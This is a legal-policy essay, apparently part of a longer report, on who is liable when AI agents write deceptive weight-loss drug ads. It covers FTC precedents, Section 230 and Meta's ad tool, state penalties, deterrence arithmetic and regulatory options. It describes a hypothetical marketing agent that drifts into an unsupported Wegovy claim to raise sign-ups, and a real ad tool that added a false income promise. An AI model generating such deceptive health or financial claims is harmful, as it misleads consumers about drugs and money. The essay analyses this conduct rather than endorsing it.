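A company can't defend itself against a civil deception charge by saying that an AI wrote the claim. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), a case about weight-loss advertising, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated the rule: "The deception need not be made with intent to deceive." Outsourcing the work doesn't help much either. The court cited an earlier case in which judges found "no merit" in a company's attempt to blame the independent telemarketers it had hired. Quillmere would have an even weaker excuse if it blamed software that it instructs, pays for and can switch off.

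Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling does not bind American courts, but they would probably reason the same way.

An executive is personally liable under the FTC Act for a company's deception if he or she knew about it and either took part or had the authority to control it. This test comes from FTC v. Amy Travel Service, a 1989 appeals case in which the court counted reckless indifference to the truth and deliberate avoidance of it as knowledge. The Quillmere manager who noticed the Wegovy lines in a weekly report and did nothing would probably meet the test. A chief executive who never opened the reports might meet it too, if complaints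 had given him a reason to look.

Drug law is harsher because shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is a crime, and a first offense can bring up to a year in prison even if the defendant didn't know about the violation. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the responsibility and the power to prevent the problem. His fine was only $250, and prosecutors use this doctrine sparingly. Still, the person who signs Quillmere's release test would have this kind of responsibility, which is a good reason to read the results carefully but may also discourage people from taking the job.

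### Agencies and affiliates

An affiliate that writes a deceptive ad is liable for it as the author. Under the FTC's long-standing test, an advertising agency is liable if it took an active part in preparing the ad and knew, or should have known, that the ad was deceptive. An agency that ran the AI agent for Quillmere would have the text of every ad and could ask for the evidence file, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

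LeadClick ran a network of affiliates that advertised for LeanSpa, a seller of weight-loss and "colon-cleanse" products. LeanSpa typically paid LeadClick $35 to $45 for each customer who enrolled in a free trial, and LeadClick passed on 80% to 90% of that to the affiliate. Many affiliates used fake news sites, where an invented reporter claimed to have tested the product and invented readers praised it. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites that had each sent LeanSpa at least 1,000 visitors through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

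LeadClick argued that it hadn't created this content. The Second Circuit held that a company can be liable for other people's deceptive ads if it knows about the deception and either participates directly or has the authority to control it. That standard is harder for the FTC to meet than "should have known," but LeadClick's employees had left plenty of evidence. They told one affiliate that news-style pages were "totally fine" and another that losing 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would sound "much more realistic" than a larger loss.

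One employee advised an affiliate to stop mentioning acai berry and write about a secret formula instead, because "we noticed a huge increase" in enrollments from pages that left acai out. As in Quillmere's loop, sales data led to a rewritten health claim and nobody consulted any evidence about the product, but here people did the rewriting. The record doesn't show that the new wording was less accurate than the old, but it is a rare enforcement record in which conversion data visibly shaped a claim.

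LeadClick's contracts required affiliates to submit their pages for approval, which gave it authority to control them. A seller that avoids such authority by not supervising its affiliates still risks liability, because courts can hold a seller responsible for the people it pays to sell, and ignoring obvious warnings can count as knowledge.

### The maker of the writing tool

Rytr sold an AI writing service with a feature that wrote reviews and testimonials. In 2024, the FTC charged that the company had given its customers the means to deceive people and that offering the feature was an unfair practice. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature had "no or de minimis legitimate use." Rytr settled that December and agreed to stop offering the feature. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew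 Ferguson, who now chairs the agency.

The FTC vacated its order limiting the AI writing tool Rytr on December 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new majority points out that the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and says that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the 2024 theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, paper and word processors.

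The objection about missing evidence is strong. The comparison with pencils is weaker because the 2024 complaint alleged that Rytr's tool added purchase details its users never provided, which a pencil can't do.

The FTC lists three situations in which a toolmaker can still be liable after the reversal: it supplies sellers with deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. A company that hosts a marketing agent for its customers looks more exposed to liability than Rytr did. Its agent writes the ads, and the company may store the text, the sales figures and warnings from its own checker, which could give it reason to know that a customer is breaking the law. A developer that only licenses a general language model learns much less about what each customer publishes.

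The same order warns that companies that use AI to deceive people "should be held accountable," so the FTC's retreat on toolmakers does not help Quillmere.

### The platform and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide, but not for content they are even partly responsible for creating or developing. If Quillmere's agent writes the Wegovy line and Meta only runs it, Section 230 probably protects Meta. Whether it protects Meta is less clear if Meta's own AI writes the line.

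In March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled in two suits by victims of stock scams advertised on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI to generate text and images, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes an example from the ruling in which a Reuters reporter asked Meta's tool for an ad about making 10% weekly returns, and the tool added a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system." The judge considered that language Meta's creation. The plaintiffs in the companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, and they lost.

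On this reasoning, if Quillmere asked Meta's tool for an ad for compounded semaglutide and the tool added "same results as Wegovy," Section 230 wouldn't cover the addition. Ads that a platform assembles from approved parts are harder to classify. The *Bouck* plaintiffs cited a Meta tool that recombines text and images, but the judge relied mainly on what the AI had generated.

Meta also argued that it couldn't have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the ads. The judge called this "confounding," since Meta had chosen to use the software. Tushnet objects that this punishes a platform for using automated review when it might have had no review at all. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. That question may matter less in drug advertising,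 because the judge inferred knowledge from scam ads that were "facially ridiculous," and a claim like "same active ingredient as Wegovy" is not ridiculous on its face.

Meta won *Bouck* in June anyway. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped create the ads, the plaintiffs were really suing over false statements about securities, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Someone who bought semaglutide wouldn't face this obstacle. But the March ruling binds no other court, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes, and the judge had to assume the allegations were true. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the treatment of AI output as Meta's own creation "unprecedented." They think the judge could have reached the same result on the narrower ground that Meta had contributed materially to the ads.

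Plaintiffs have tried other ways around Section 230. LeadClick lost its immunity because it had helped develop the deceptive content. In *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230*, Goldman feared that this result would free consumer agencies from the statute altogether. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Calise v. Meta* also allows people to sue over a platform's own promises. Such a claim failed in *Bouck*, where the judge read Meta's terms of service as imposing duties on users rather than on Meta.

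State officials have tried persuasion. On December 17, 2025, 35 attorneys general wrote to Meta about AI-generated weight-loss ads, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Crack Down* (2025). The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Pushes Meta to Act* describes an ad in which an AI-generated model loses 208 pounds in three weeks, and others with fake nurses, pharmacists and police officers. Besides enforcing its existing policies, the attorneys general want Meta to:

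- accept US prescription drug ads only for FDA-approved drugs
- require weight-loss ads to disclose risks and side effects
- ban AI-generated content from ads for weight-loss drugs
- label AI content more clearly and get better at detecting it
- direct people who search for weight-loss products to safety information.

The letter is a request, and Meta has a financial reason to move slowly. Buntz cites a Reuters report that Meta had projected that a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Less than four months after the letter, a search of Meta's ad library still found thousands of active Medvi ads. Banning AI content would also remove honest ads, including Quillmere's "Ask a clinician" if its agent wrote the text.

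### What agencies, states and rivals can collect

Until 2021, the FTC could ask a federal court to make a deceptive advertiser return its gains. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the provision the FTC had been using, section 13(b) of the FTC Act, doesn't authorize such payments. The decision undid a $1.27 billion award against a payday lending business. The FTC had won $11.9 million from LeadClick under the old reading and would need another legal basis for that award today.

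The FTC's remaining general route to refunds is slow because it must first obtain an administrative order, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That could be difficult to show if an agent wrote the ad and no employee read it. The FTC can get money more directly when a company has broken a specific rule or a statute such as ROSCA, the subscription law. In its suit against Hims & Hers, the FTC seeks money partly under ROSCA. It would have had a harder path to refunds if it had charged the company only with misleading health claims.

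Civil penalties are also possible. If the FTC has ruled in a contested case that a practice is deceptive, it can send other companies a notice of penalty offenses about it. A company that receives the notice and engages in the practice anyway risks a penalty for each violation, up to the maximum for breaching an FTC order. In April 2023, the agency sent notices about unsupported product claims to roughly 670 companies, mainly sellers of supplements, nonprescription drugs and similar products. After receiving a notice, Quillmere couldn't claim that it didn't know the rule. It is less clear whether the company would have the knowledge required for a penalty if it knew the rule but not what its agent wrote.

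The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, also allows penalties for knowing violations. It covers testimonials from customers who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, and from people who never used the product. The rule would cover an invented patient, but it applies less clearly to an invented doctor because it concerns testimonials from consumers and celebrities.

The FDA's warning letters carry no fine. Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance* notes that companies that don't correct their violations risk seizure of the drugs or an injunction, both of which require court action. Seizure would harm the pharmacy that holds the stock more than a telehealth seller that owns none.

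The FDA can also put pressure on sellers before going to court. After Hims & Hers promoted a compounded semaglutide pill in early 2026, the FDA announced that it would restrict the supply of GLP-1 ingredients to companies mass-marketing compounded versions, and the health department's general counsel said he would refer Hims & Hers to the Justice Department (Palmer and Koblitz, 2026, *The Government's Warning Shot*). The company withdrew the pill. A seller probably fears losing access to the ingredient more than receiving a letter about two sentences on a website, because the loss would threaten its whole business.

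AMG didn't affect the states' consumer laws. In the Hims & Hers case, Utah and California seek restitution and civil penalties, and the Utah Department of Commerce says the plaintiffs also want the company to give up its profits. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that in December 2025 Connecticut sent cease-and-desist letters to weight-loss spas over their GLP-1 marketing. Olshan's *State Attorneys General, NAD and Social Media Platforms* describes the states as filling a gap left by weak federal enforcement.

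State penalties can be very large because courts may count violations by the thousand. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation, but there were more than 240,000 violations. An agent that writes 40 ads a day and shows each to 5,000 people could quickly reach a similar count.

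Private plaintiffs can also combine small claims into a large one. The spam suit against Medvi covers 100,000 people and claims $1,000 per email. If each person received one email, the total would be $100 million, about a quarter of the company's 2025 sales.

Competitors have sued often. By August 2025, Novo Nordisk had filed more than 130 federal suits over compounded semaglutide and by its own count had obtained more than 40 permanent injunctions. Eli Lilly sued four telehealth sellers of compounded tirzepatide in April 2025. An injunction stops the advertising claims, but the seller keeps its earlier profits unless the court also awards money. To collect damages, Lilly would have to show that false claims cost it sales, which is hard when many buyers of a cheap version couldn't have afforded Zepbound. Palmer and Koblitz report that in February 2026 Novo Nordisk also sued Hims & Hers for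 patent infringement, which doesn't depend on what any ad says.

### The price of an unlawful claim

Suppose ads with the Wegovy line get 10 million views in a year. At the rates from Quillmere's first round, they would bring in 30,000 more sign-ups than the careful ad. At $100 of profit per sign-up, Quillmere would gain $3 million. Suppose also that the chance of a regulator or court ever making Quillmere pay is 10%.

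A company that cares only about money will keep making the claim if the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. To deter it, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of paying. Here that is $3 million ÷ 0.1, or $30 million.

| Chance of having to pay | Penalty needed to deter | Number of NextMed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 million | 20 |
| 50% | $6 million | 40 |
| 10% | $30 million | 200 |
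| 1% | $300 million | 2,000 |

Delay raises these figures. If the penalty comes three years after the gain and the company could earn 10% a year on the money, $30 million becomes about $40 million. Delay is normal in this market. On December 3, the National Consumers League (2026) urged the FTC to speed up an investigation of GLP-1 advertising that the League and 12 other organizations had requested a year earlier.

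NextMed's $150,000 looks tiny by comparison. If a seller had a 10% chance of paying that amount, it would be deterred only if it stood to gain less than $15,000. The Wegovy line earns $15,000 from 50,000 views, the number that ten of the agent's variants get in their first test. The FTC didn't explain in its announcement how it set the amount.

NextMed lost more than the payment, though. It presumably paid lawyers throughout the investigation, and it had to give up the claims and billing practices that brought in customers. The order also binds its two executives personally. Each later violation could cost up to $53,088, so about 565 violations would bring the maximum to $30 million. If a court counted each ad as a violation, an agent writing 25 unlawful ads a day would reach that number in 23 days. The law may therefore deter a company already under an order quite well. The weakness is the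 first penalty, the only one that matters to a seller that has never been caught.

Drift complicates the calculation because Quillmere decided how much to spend on checking ads, but never decided to make the claim. Reading 300 ads a week takes 1,300 hours a year, or $130,000 at $100 an hour for a reviewer's time. Lost sales cost much more, $3 million, and the company may not know about them until the checks remove the Wegovy line and revenue falls. A penalty that exceeds the cost of reviewers but not the lost sales could lead a company to hire reviewers and then overrule them.

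A penalty doesn't deter a company that has no money left to pay it. LeadClick sent $8.2 million to its parent company and then stopped operating in 2011, five years before it lost its appeal. The trial court ordered the parent to give up $4.1 million of that, but the Second Circuit reversed the order. Holding executives personally liable helps here, because they remain liable after the company closes.

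### Approval lists, bans and labels

The duty to hold evidence before advertising is hard to enforce because a regulator can't tell from the ad whether the company has that evidence. A rule is easier to enforce if violations are visible in the ad itself. If such a rule raised the chance of having to pay from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter the violation in the Quillmere example would fall from $30 million to $6 million.

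An EU regulation allows a company to make a health claim about food only if the European Commission has authorized the claim, normally after a scientific review, and the company follows the conditions attached to it. It also forbids claims about the rate or amount of weight loss and references to recommendations by individual doctors. Applied to drugs, those two prohibitions would have covered NextMed's claim of 53 pounds of weight loss and Medvi's fake doctors without anyone having to check a file. But they would also prevent a company from advertising weight-loss results from an excellent trial. Approval can also be very slow. More than 2,000 claims about plant ingredients have been waiting since around 2010.

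The UK's ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public is even easier to check, but it also stops honest sellers from advertising their prices, which may raise prices. In 1972, the economist Lee Benham compared eyeglass prices across American states and found them at least 25% higher where the law prohibited advertising. The harm might be smaller for drugs, since patients can still learn about them from clinicians. An American ban would probably violate the First Amendment. Meta is a private company, so it could limit drug ads to FDA-approved drugs, as the attorneys general want, though government pressure to do so might also raise constitutional questions.

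New York's law on "synthetic performers," signed in December 2025 and in effect since June 2026, requires a conspicuous notice when an ad includes an AI-made person who isn't recognizable as anyone real. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. If an AI doctor raised profits as much as the Wegovy line, one ad shown to 5,000 people would earn an extra $1,500, more than the first fine. The law applies only to advertisers with actual knowledge, so it may not cover a company whose agent generated a nurse that no employee saw.

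The table shows how these duties would apply to the claims in the GLP-1 cases if the EU's food rules and the UK's ban covered American drug ads.

| Claim | Duty to hold evidence | EU-style approval | UK-style ban | New York's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented average weight loss | Forbids it, but only the file shows the violation | Forbids any amount, true or false | Forbids the ad | No effect |
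| "FDA-approved" drug or pharmacy | Adds little, because the claim is false anyway | Forbids it unless a regulator makes a mistake | Forbids the ad | No effect |
| "Same active ingredient as Wegovy" | Pharmacy records may support the words, but not the implication | Depends on the regulator | Forbids the ad | No effect |
| Fake patients | Forbids them | Leaves the pictures unchecked | Forbids them in drug ads | Requires a notice if AI made the person, but misses NextMed's real people |
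| Fake doctors | Forbids them | Forbids doctors' recommendations, real or fake | Forbids them in drug ads | Requires a notice, but leaves the endorsement in place |
| Seller's name on the vial | Adds little to the labeling rule | Leaves the picture unchecked | Forbids the picture in ads | No effect |
| Price or consultation that doesn't match the checkout | Forbids it, but only a purchase reveals it | Doesn't cover it | May allow it if the ad promotes only the service | No effect |

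The ban catches the most claims but is also the most burdensome option. Disclosure requires honest advertisers to add only one line of text, but it addresses just two of the seven types of claim and eliminates neither.

A short list of forbidden phrases might work better. Calling a compounded drug "FDA-approved" or "generic Wegovy" is never accurate, so banning those words wouldn't restrict truthful advertising, and software could search for them. The FDA moved in this direction in February 2026, when it announced that companies can't call compounded products generic versions of approved drugs, say they are the same as those drugs, or say they have the "same active ingredient." Palmer and Koblitz read the last restriction as applying even when the statement is true. Enforcing that restriction would be the most valuable, since automated checkers tend to approve the phrase, but it is also the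 most likely to be struck down in court.
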